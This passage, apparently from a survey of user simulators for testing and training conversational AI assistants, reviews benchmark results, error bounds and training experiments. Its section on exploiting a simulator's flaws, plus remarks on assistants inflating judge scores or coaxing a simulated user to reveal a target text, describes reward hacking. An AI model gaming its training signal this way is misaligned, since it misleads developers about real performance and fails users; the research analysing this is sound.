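DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants with one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
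| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Averaging such different measures can hide the result a developer needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people, but scored only 26.4 for communication style and 60.3 overall. A developer who wants to estimate success rates might prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error was 0.119, but someone training an assistant to cope with terse customers would not.

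Four small models that their developers had fine-tuned to act as users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM, trained on the WildChat conversations, scored 62.0. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that more realistic user models lower an assistant's apparent performance, but a low success rate does not by itself show realism, because the agent also fails when a simulated customer forgets what to ask for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the low success rates here to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions.

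The researchers also tried prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like people. On 50 tasks, they asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Correcting one behaviour can therefore distort another, though the researchers tested only one prompt on one model, and a better prompt might work.

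The survey answers also cast doubt on the benchmark's score. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. A simulator that reproduced the 63.6% exactly would be predicting database matches, which are only loosely related to whether customers think they got what they wanted. The simulator's ratings don't solve this problem, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale.

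### Different simulators and different speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked how much the choice of simulator matters and whether simulators represent some people better than others. GPT-4o, acting as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than three points, and the newer model's training data may have included the benchmark. Even so, a developer who tested two versions of an assistant with different simulators could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the assistant.

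To compare the simulated user with people, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 members.

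| Group | Agent's success with people | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

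The difference in success between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited by both race and dialect, the result cannot show which features of the conversations caused the difference. Differences between countries were not significant. The dialect gap was widest among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the second group had only 22 people.

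This comparison measures every group against the same simulated customer, so the error is largest for the groups whose results differ most from that customer's. Adjusting the simulated customer reduced the error for some groups and raised it for others. Telling it to use polite expressions sparingly reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving it a local name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but raised it for Kenyans by 8.6. Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers reassigned tasks to difficulty levels after each adjustment.

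### Why people did better on the hardest tasks

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent did better with real people than with a simulated customer on the hardest tasks, but worse on some easier ones. The agent had never completed the hardest tasks with the simulated customer, but it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American participants. On tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with people.

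The way the researchers defined difficulty partly explains this. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each level from no successes to five. The simulated success rate at the hardest level is therefore zero by definition, so any difference in the results with real people makes the simulator look too pessimistic. The reverse is true at the easiest level, where every simulated run succeeded.

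With only five runs per task, chance also has a large effect on the results. A task that the simulated customer has a true 20% chance of completing will fail all five times 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it did, running the same simulator again would probably make the first result look like an underestimate. The prompt limiting politeness was a small change, yet 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. Chance is probably not the only cause, because a task with a true completion rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row only about 16% of the time.

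A cooperative customer can also do the task badly. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 40.0% of the simulated failures to the user alone. One retail instruction has the customer ask about splitting a payment, then cancelling the most expensive item, then switching everything to the cheapest options, and finally cancel the whole order. A language model may misread such an instruction the same way in every run, while people will read it in different ways and some will get it right. Flawed tasks could have a similar effect if the outcome depends on which of several reasonable choices the customer makes.

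The middle levels are more informative, since the simulator can err in either direction there. The shortfall at the 60% level suggests that the simulated customer was too easy, though with only three tasks per level, one odd task could account for much of it. The agent succeeded in 50.0% of simulated runs and 45.2% of conversations with Americans, but these overall averages are less informative than they seem, because choosing equal numbers of tasks at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% fixed the simulated average at 50% in advance.

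### Ranking assistants

A simulator that is too easy on every assistant by the same amount will still rank them correctly. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models. Participants either worked through a mathematics problem with the assistant as their tutor or wrote a document with its help, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the user in new conversations with the same models, and used a language model to rate these conversations.

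They compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing when the simulator knew only the task and reasoned before each message. Adding a user profile, with details such as message length, how often the person asked for clarification and what kind of document they liked, raised it to 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones.

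This is the most favourable result among these studies, but it depends on the researchers having extracted each profile from the same human conversation that the simulator was then supposed to match. A developer testing a new assistant can reuse old profiles, as Dou and colleagues later did to compare 18 models, but has no conversations with future users from which to extract new ones.

The agreement is also much weaker for individual conversations, with correlations of 0.36 for tutoring and 0.33 for writing. Even two participants who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave ratings more than one point apart 41.9% of the time. Averaging removes much of that variation, but in reinforcement learning the trainer compares individual conversations held with nearly identical versions of one policy, which is harder than distinguishing a weak model from a strong one.

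Simulators with more convincing messages did not always give better rankings. In tutoring, the simulator that was hardest for a language-model judge to tell from people used a profile of writing style and a length limit, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.63. A simulator that used a profile of how the person interacted was easier to detect, but its correlation was 0.77. Whether a student asks for another explanation affects the lesson more than their spelling does.

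### A deliberately bad shop assistant

None of these comparisons show how a simulator would behave with an assistant unlike those it was built for. Meshi and colleagues designed *ConvApparel* to test this. They collected 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants shopping for clothes, and sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant. It misinterpreted keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue with incomplete information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, and average satisfaction was 0.23 and 0.38, respectively.

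The researchers then built two simulators using only conversations with the good assistant. One was a fine-tuned model, and the other received three similar human conversations as examples before each message. In conversations with the bad assistant, both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A third simulator had only a prompt, with an instruction to leave if it became too annoyed. Meshi and Goldman (2026) wrote in Google's summary of the work that it stayed "unnaturally polite and patient".

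This matters for training because a policy that becomes annoying should lose reward, and with the prompted shopper it might not. The two simulators built from data did better here, even though the classifier identified nearly all their conversations as artificial, so sounding human and reacting like a human are partly separate abilities.

The test has so far covered only one kind of bad assistant. An assistant that repeats itself or talks too much might provoke different reactions. The measure of frustration is also indirect, because a language model judged it from the transcripts. Its judgements correlated only weakly (0.17) with the frustration participants reported. Human observers did no better, at 0.12, which suggests that users don't put much of their frustration into words. The simulators may therefore reproduce how annoyance looks in a transcript without reproducing when people feel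 it.

Meshi and colleagues do not settle how realistic a simulator must be for training. Suh and colleagues address that question more directly. They judge a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it works with people.

### What the human participants can represent

Most of the real people in these studies were also playing a role. In the τ-bench experiments, participants pretended to have the goals described on an instruction sheet. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failed human conversations they examined. Some of those users may have misread the sheet, a mistake real customers can't make because their goals are their own. The success rate with participants could therefore be lower than with real customers, which would exaggerate the simulators' advantage. On the other hand, paid participants have a reason to stay to the end, whereas real customers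 might give up if the conversation goes badly.

Quality control can also narrow the range of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the part well and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had approved, so the filter may have removed some awkward but genuine behaviour. Participants in *SimulatorArena* at least chose their own problem or topic, and those in *ConvApparel* shopped as if for themselves, though the result had no real consequences for either group.

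A simulator could match people's averages perfectly and still fail to reproduce the variety among them. In the τ-bench study, polite expressions appear in 15.3% of people's turns. That could mean everyone is polite about one turn in seven, or that a few people are always polite and the rest never are. The User-Sim Index would score the two cases alike because it compares averages over the whole group. But an assistant could tell from an early message what kind of user it is talking to only in the second case.

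*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing and reports a large gap in the distribution of behaviours. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely than using either alone. But a mixture can have the right overall proportion of each trait and still include simulated users whose combination of traits no real person has. Checking for this requires several conversations from each person, to separate lasting differences between people from variation in one person's behaviour. The τ-bench study has 495 conversations from 451 people, about 1.1 each. *SimulatorArena* has more than eight per participant on average, and Wang, Geng and colleagues collected more than fourteen.

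## Training on recorded or simulated conversations

A shop training a new assistant usually has records of customers' chats with the old one. It can train the new assistant on those chats or build a simulated customer for it to practise with. Either way, the training conversations differ from the ones the new assistant will have with real customers.

### Learning from a fixed log

The simplest way to use a log is to fine-tune the policy on the recorded assistant's messages, perhaps keeping only the conversations that went well. The policy then learns to imitate that assistant, including its faults.

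Reinforcement learning on recorded conversations lets the policy try its own replies. Suh and colleagues used a common version of this method as a comparison for their simulators. A conversation with four user messages becomes four exercises. In each one, the policy reads the recorded conversation up to and including one of those messages and writes a reply, a judge scores the reply, and the exercise ends. The next exercise uses the recorded text, which contains the original assistant's reply instead of the one the policy has just written.

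Suppose the old assistant always began by asking for the order number, and many customers typed "dont have it". The new policy can practise answering that message. But if it instead begins with "What would you like to change?", the log contains no customer's answer to that question. The exercise also ends before the customer replies, so the policy can't learn how useful a question is, and it won't learn to ask one unless the judge happens to score questions highly.

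In 2013, Young and colleagues noted a similar difficulty with one of the methods they reviewed. The method can learn from a fixed set of dialogues, but it can be hard to find a set varied enough to teach a policy that differs much from the one used to collect the dialogues.

*Offline reinforcement learning* estimates the return of each possible message from what followed similar messages in a log. Hong and colleagues applied it to their imagined conversations, in which GPT-3.5 had written both sides. The method can combine a good opening from one conversation with a good ending from another, which plain imitation does not aim to do. However, a message that rarely occurs in the log may get a high estimate by mistake, and the log contains nothing to correct it. Offline methods therefore make pessimistic estimates for rare messages, which also keeps the policy close to what the log covers.

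Twelve people rated the resulting assistants on a five-point scale, using dialogues with difficult users, such as a learner who overstates what they know. In a teaching task, average satisfaction was 3.7 with offline reinforcement learning and 1.8 with imitation. In a travel task, the averages were 3.4 and 1.9. The dialogues used three openings per task. The researchers chose user behaviour that the imagined conversations lacked, so the difference would probably be smaller with ordinary users.

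Snell and colleagues reused failed conversations by changing the task afterwards. Their log contains about 400,000 conversations about flights, in which the agent can see a table of 30 flights and the customer cannot. If the agent wrongly told a customer that no flight was suitable, the researchers can swap in a table where that is true, which turns the failure into an example of success. The swap is valid because the customer's replies did not depend on the table. In a bargaining task, raising the value of what the agent received would not be a valid way to turn a bad deal into a good one, because what the agent received depended mainly on the other party's replies. A policy trained on the altered record would learn to act as if everyone were that generous.

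The flight assistant completed 88% of its tasks with relabelling, the same as the reported human figure, and 66% without it. But a language model played the customer in this test. Recorded conversations don't contain replies to a new assistant's questions, so even researchers who train without a simulator often need one for testing.

### How errors add up over a conversation

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives two limits on how much these mismatches can matter, one for logs and one for simulators. Both use the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. For example, suppose the old assistant asked for the order number 50% of the time and asked what should change the other 50%. If the new one asks for the order number 47.5% of the time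 and what should change 52.5% of the time, the sum is 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05.

For logs, let *H* be the number of turns, numbered from 0 to *H* − 1, and let *R* be the largest possible size of the reward on any turn. Let εᵢ be the difference between the old and new policies on turn *i*, averaged over the histories that the old policy produces. The expected returns of the two policies then differ by at most

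R · Σᵢ (H − i) · εᵢ

The weight is H − i because a difference that arises on turn *i* can affect the reward on that turn and every later one, a total of H − i turns. Both policies start from the same histories. On each turn, the new policy's different choices can add at most εᵢ to the difference between the histories that arise under the two policies. The users' replies can't add to this difference, because users follow the same rule in both cases.

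For simulators, the policy stays the same and the user changes. Let δᵢ be the difference between real users' replies and the simulator's on turn *i*, averaged over real conversations with that policy. The policy's return with real users differs from its return in simulation by at most

R · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ

If the largest reward is 1 per turn and the error is 0.05 on every turn, both formulas give the same figures.

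| Turns | Calculation | Bound | Highest possible return | Bound as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) | 0.75 | 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.05 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) | 2.75 | 10 | 27.5% |
| 20 | 0.05 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) | 10.5 | 20 | 52.5% |

These figures are worst cases. How close a real conversation comes to them depends on whether an early error has lasting effects. Suppose the simulated customer never leaves early, while real customers leave after 2.5% of the assistant's messages. While the customer is there, the simulator's error is 0.05 per turn, the sum of 0.025 for the probability of leaving and 0.025 for the probability of staying. If the assistant earns 1 for each message after which the customer is still there, it scores 5 over five turns in simulation and 4.64 with real customers. Over ten turns, it scores 10 and 8.72. The losses of 0.36 and 1.28 are almost half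 the bounds. They cannot exceed half in this example, because its rewards are never below 0, while the bounds allow for rewards as low as −1.

Leaving reduces the reward this much because it is permanent. If the customer only paused, and each pause removed the reward for a single turn, the loss would be about 0.13 over five turns and 0.25 over ten. It would grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than faster than it.

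The bound for logs limits improvement as well as harm. A much better policy has to differ from the old one, so a large bound is not bad in itself. Training is difficult because the histories can change. With an error of 0.05 per turn, the histories at the start of the tenth turn may differ by up to 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 2, and the log may have few or no examples of how to continue from the new ones.

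The bound for simulators depends on the assistant's policy, since δᵢ is an average over that policy's conversations. A simulator that predicted customers well when they talked to last month's assistant may predict them badly after the policy changes.

### An experiment with a stand-in for the human user

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, using Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, as the assistant. In the mathematics task, the assistant tutored a student through a hard problem and earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct. In the editing task, it helped a user revise a document from vague instructions. Its reward was the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the final document shares with a target text. Conversations could last up to seven exchanges.

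One assistant trained on fixed logs, a second trained with Qwen2.5-7B prompted to play the user, and a third trained with a simulated user made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on recorded user messages. The results are averages over three runs on 200 test problems per task.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
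| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The editing results do not support the paper's summary that interactive training consistently beats training on logs. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator did worse in editing than both the assistant trained on logs and the untrained model. Its conversations were also the longest, at about 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,300 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Training with the fine-tuned simulator beat training on logs by 0.8 points in editing, which is less than the variation between runs, and by a much clearer 6.5 points in mathematics.

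The simulated user had the target text in its prompt, which may explain the editing result. Wang and colleagues observed that prompted simulators tended to accept wrong answers or give away the solution too early. An assistant could learn to get such a user to reveal the text, a skill that would be useless with a user who withheld it.

No people took part in this experiment, so it gives no evidence that either simulator resembles a person. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user both in the "human" conversations used for fine-tuning and in the final test. The fine-tuned simulator had therefore learned from the test user, and it produced the better assistant on both tasks. This result supports the theory if one treats Qwen3-235B as a stand-in for people.

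The gains may not come mainly from better conversation either. The researchers examined 29 mathematics problems that the starting model got wrong and the final assistant got right. In 62% of them, the assistant solved the problem more directly. The theory predicts better recovery from the assistant's own mistakes, but these cases needed no recovery.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's flaws

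Training makes high-scoring messages more likely, including those that score highly because they trigger an error in the simulator. A policy can therefore learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator without detecting it.

Suppose the shop's simulated customer is too agreeable. If the assistant guesses what the customer wants and announces that the order is fixed, the simulated customer accepts this, and the conversation counts as a success 90% of the time. Real customers would be satisfied 40% of the time. If the assistant first asks what the customer wants, it succeeds 80% of the time with both simulated and real customers.

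| | Share of conversations with a guess | Success in simulation | Success with real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| After training | 100% | 90% | 40% |

Before training, the simulator looks accurate because its success rate is within one point of the real one. Its flaw affects only conversations in which the assistant guesses, and the assistant rarely does so at this stage. Training then makes the assistant guess more often. The developer sees the simulated success rate rise by ten points, while the real rate falls by half.

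Young and colleagues warned that policy optimisation in the spoken-dialogue systems of their time was "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator". A system could therefore score very well with the simulator it had trained on and then do poorly in field trials. They recommended training on one simulator and testing on another. In the shop example, testing with a second simulated customer who rejected wrong guesses would expose the problem before the system served real customers.

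Testing the assistant on a second simulator works only if the two simulators have different flaws. Two language models prompted to act as customers may well both be too agreeable, and an assistant that relies on this would still pass the test.

Simulated users who are easy to help can also hide a real difference between assistants. Hong and colleagues tested their trained travel assistant and a prompted GPT-3.5 on 50 simulated travellers, each with a favourite activity written into the prompt. The travellers described their tastes so plainly that both assistants usually found the activity eventually, the trained one 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. The gap was much larger for first recommendations, which were correct 44% of the time for the trained assistant and 18% for GPT-3.5. An assistant would need to ask better questions to help real travellers who are unsure what they like.

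### One assistant trained with four simulators

Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They started every assistant from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, and used the same judges, scoring instructions and learning algorithm. The main comparison used four simulators, all built from Qwen2.5-14B. Three were the role-playing versions described earlier (plain, with real opening messages, and with real openings plus a persona). The fourth was fine-tuned on WildChat and also started from real openings.

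On each training step, the researchers ran five conversations for each of 64 user intents, with at most five user messages per conversation. Judges scored the conversations, and the update compared the five scores for each intent. The user had the same persona in all five, so that the assistant would not receive credit for happening to meet a patient user.

A run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, and three days on eight processors. In 2013, Young and colleagues estimated that optimising a realistic system would take about that many dialogues, which they considered too many for training with people.

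The researchers then recruited 283 people to judge three of the assistants: the starting model, the one trained with the plain role-playing simulator and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read it. Participants then wrote at least five messages. After each message, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

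| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing training over the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator training over the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator training over role-playing training | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

On the whole, participants did not notice an improvement in the assistant trained on 100,000 conversations with a role-playing simulator. They modestly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting model, whose reply they still chose about four times in ten. In their comments, they often described the preferred assistant as more personal and more engaged with the conversation, but sometimes found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, but often found its replies stiff and full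 of bullet points.

The plain role-playing simulator wrote its own openings, while the fine-tuned one started from real messages, so the result of the comparison with people combines the effects of better openings and better replies. In that comparison, each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants often had to continue from text the other had written. The study therefore measures how well each assistant writes the next message more directly than how well it would handle a whole conversation.

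### Openings, personas and recorded conversations

An automated test using WildBench separates the effect of openings from that of replies. WildBench contains 1,024 difficult conversations that real users had with language models, each with a checklist of about eleven requirements for the last reply. The assistant reads the conversation and writes that reply, and three language models that had no part in the training vote on whether it meets each requirement. Suh and colleagues also tested an assistant trained on recorded conversations by the one-reply-at-a-time method described earlier.

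| Training | Win rate over the starting model | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing, simulated openings | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Recorded conversations | 67.9% | 61.0% |

Real openings helped, but adding personas made little difference. The assistant trained with both beat the one trained with real openings alone in 51.0% of comparisons, which is within the win rates' margin of error of about 2.7 points. The researchers drew the personas from a small pool that included impatient users, careless typists and people who ask side questions, so a richer set might do more. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with role-playing and the same real openings in 60.0% of comparisons,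 so the simulator's replies matter as well as its openings.

On WildBench, training on recorded conversations (logs) beat training with every role-playing simulator and tied with the fine-tuned one, at 49.3% in a direct comparison. WildBench favours logs because it tests single replies to recorded conversations, which is what the log-trained assistant practised, and its scores can't reflect the value of a question that helps later in the conversation. When Suh and colleagues had the assistants hold whole conversations with simulated users, the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator outscored the log-trained one by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, whichever simulator played the user. They did not include the log-trained assistant in their study with people.

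Wang and colleagues' editing results fit the same pattern. A prompted simulator can be worse than no simulator, because it replaces the mismatch between old and new assistants with a possibly larger one between simulated and real users.

### Larger simulators and different tasks

Using a more capable model to role-play the user did little to improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues tried two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, in their persona simulator. The resulting assistants beat the starting model 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the assistant trained with the original simulator. A more capable model may write more fluent messages that are no closer to what a user would write.

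Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, but the gains were uneven. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the starting model 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, so almost all the gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion. The simulators' perplexity on real users' messages improved more between 7 and 14 billion, from 4.85 to 4.22, than between 14 and 32 billion, from 4.22 to 4.01. Perplexity would therefore have been a poor guide to how much each increase in size improved the assistants.

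Other measures of realism gave similarly mixed results. Simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages were closer to real ones in meaning and length, and when they ended the conversation at the right time. Matching users' capitalisation or average word length showed no such relation. These patterns are only suggestive because so few simulators were compared, but when a simulator leaves could plausibly affect training. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, so an assistant trained with them rarely encountered a user who had finished.

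The benefit of training with the fine-tuned simulator also depended on the task. Compared with plain role-playing, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing, but the difference in mathematics and coding was not statistically significant. Success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on whether the model can solve the problem, while creative writing depends more on finding out what the user wants and following it. The study with people used only writing tasks, so its 58% probably overstates the benefit for a typical mix of requests.

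### Testing with a different simulator

Suh and colleagues then used the older method of testing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. They also fine-tuned another simulator on later WildChat conversations and used it only for testing. The first fine-tuned simulator was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The test simulator's training data came mostly from conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and the two datasets did not overlap.

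The scores below are the judges' averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
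| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In the first row, the assistant trained with plain role-playing looks as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but in the last row it is almost 10 points behind. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have seen a gain of 20 points and missed this gap. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did best in every row, including those for simulators it had not been trained with.

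When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in longer conversations. They fell faster for an assistant trained with role-playing and real openings than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which widened the difference between the two. When the role-playing simulator played the user, scores stayed roughly level. One would expect this pattern if errors accumulate, although the longer conversations may also have been harder from the start.

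The test with later users is not fully independent, because both fine-tuned simulators were built with the same base model, the same training method and data from the same website, so they may share flaws. At least, any such flaws would not be shared by a model that is only prompted to role-play a user.

Testing with another simulator ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but overstated the progress. Even with the most realistic simulated users, the judges scored the assistant trained with plain role-playing about 12 points above the starting model, while people preferred neither. Changing the simulator cannot explain this gap. The judges were the same two models that had supplied the reward in training, so the assistant had probably learned to raise their scores in ways that people did not value. The writing tasks in the human study may also explain part of the gap.

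### How far the result extends

The assistants in these experiments were small, with 3 billion parameters in the main comparison and 1.5 billion in a repeat that gave the same ranking. A stronger starting model might already have the conversational habits that the small ones learned from the fine-tuned simulator, or it might learn to exploit a simulator's flaws more quickly. The 16 training runs covered each combination of eight simulators and two assistant sizes once. The confidence intervals therefore account for the choice of test conversations and participants, but not for variation between repeated training runs.

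All the conversations were in English and open-ended. The shop's assistant, by contrast, has to consult a database and follow a policy, and its customers have precise conditions such as a Friday deadline. A simulator trained on WildChat with only a short summary of the user's intent has trouble following such long, detailed instructions. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting conversations from each specialised field like this one and training a simulator on them.

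The limit of five user messages covers 91% of WildChat conversations, but the results don't show what happens in longer ones, where the bounds grow fastest. The fine-tuned simulator also stayed fixed while the assistant changed, so a longer training run could have taken the simulator further from the data it was fine-tuned on.

Suh and colleagues propose combining the two sources of data. The trainer would cut off a real conversation at any turn and let the simulator continue it for only a few turns. With an error of 0.05 per turn, the simulator bound for a two-turn continuation is 0.05 × (2 + 1) = 0.15, compared with 0.75 for five turns. The real part of the conversation still contains the old assistant's messages, so some of the mismatch from logs returns. A short continuation also limits what the assistant can learn. If the shop's assistant asks about timing and the answer only affects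 the order four turns later, a two-turn continuation ends before that effect appears.

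## Training on conversations with real users

If the shop trains its assistant on live conversations, real customers reply to the new assistant's own messages. The trainer needs no simulator, so the bound on simulator error falls to zero. But the trainer loses control of the environment. With a real customer, the trainer can't restart the conversation, try a second message at the same point or repeat the exchange a thousand times, all of which are possible with a simulated customer.

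### One reply to each message

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the group comparison described at the start, needs several conversations that begin from the same point. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical use in training Composer, the agent in Cursor's code editor that writes and edits programs. For each training problem, Cursor runs a fixed number of attempts in simulated coding sessions, then updates the model to favour the better ones.

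The shop gets only one attempt with each real customer, so each group contains a single score. That score is also the group's average, so the difference between them is always zero and GRPO gets no training signal.

The trainer can instead compare each conversation with the average of many others. The update is still correct on average but noisier, because each conversation's outcome depends partly on which customer the assistant happened to meet. Suppose one opening question leads to a successful order 62% of the time and another 60%. The shop would need about 9,300 conversations with each question to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

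Researchers have found several substitutes for the missing second conversation.

| Method | What the person supplies | What replaces a second continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates | A rating at the end | A prediction based on earlier conversations in similar situations |
| Large batches | Ordinary use of the product | Results from many other users |
| A reward model | Requests and past messages | A model's scores for several replies to the same request |
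| Self-distillation | The next message | The probability of the same reply with and without that message |

A reward model can score any number of replies to one prompt, which is why it is central to the standard procedure that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But the scores only estimate the quality of replies that no user has answered. A company can also show one person two replies and ask which is better, as Suh and colleagues did in their human study. The conversation continues from only one of them, so nobody finds out how it would have gone after the other.

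### Learning from 252 callers

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) reports an early attempt to train a POMDP dialogue system from scratch through conversations with people. The system gave telephone callers information about roughly 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. The researchers recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, users pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system earned 20 points for a success and lost 1 for every turn.

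Conventional methods needed about 100,000 dialogues. To learn from far fewer, the researchers reduced the belief state to four features, including the probabilities of the two most likely dialogue states, and limited the policy to eleven basic actions. They estimated Q(b, a), the expected return from taking action *a* in belief *b*, with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that assumes similar situations have similar values. Each call therefore also improves the estimates for situations similar to those that occurred in it.

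A Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each value is, and Gašić and colleagues used this to make exploration less harmful. The usual rule, ε-greedy, picks a random action on a small share of turns, even if that action has already proved bad. The researchers instead drew one random value for each action from its estimated distribution and took the action with the highest draw.

For example, suppose the system estimates that naming a pub is worth 10 points with a standard deviation of 1, asking another question is worth 8 with a standard deviation of 3, and saying goodbye is worth 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The sampling rule asks the question about 26% of the time, because it might be better than naming a pub. It almost never says goodbye. An ε-greedy system that acted at random on 10% of turns would say goodbye on one turn in thirty, no matter how much evidence it had that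 this annoyed callers.

The experiment lasted 24 days and collected 2,960 dialogues from 252 users. The system began with a random policy and updated it after every call. In one early call, a user asked whether a pub allowed children, the system gave the pub's phone number, and the user asked again. When the user said goodbye, the system replied, "Let me confirm. You are looking for a French restaurant." Less than a week later, another caller found a suitable pub and all its details in a few turns.

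After 680 dialogues, the system's user-rated success rate did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained to convergence on a simulated user. The comparison used the system's latest 400 dialogues and 466 from the simulator-trained policy, so it could have missed a difference of about five percentage points. However, the system was at a disadvantage because it was still exploring during those calls and its speech recogniser made slightly more errors than in the comparison calls.

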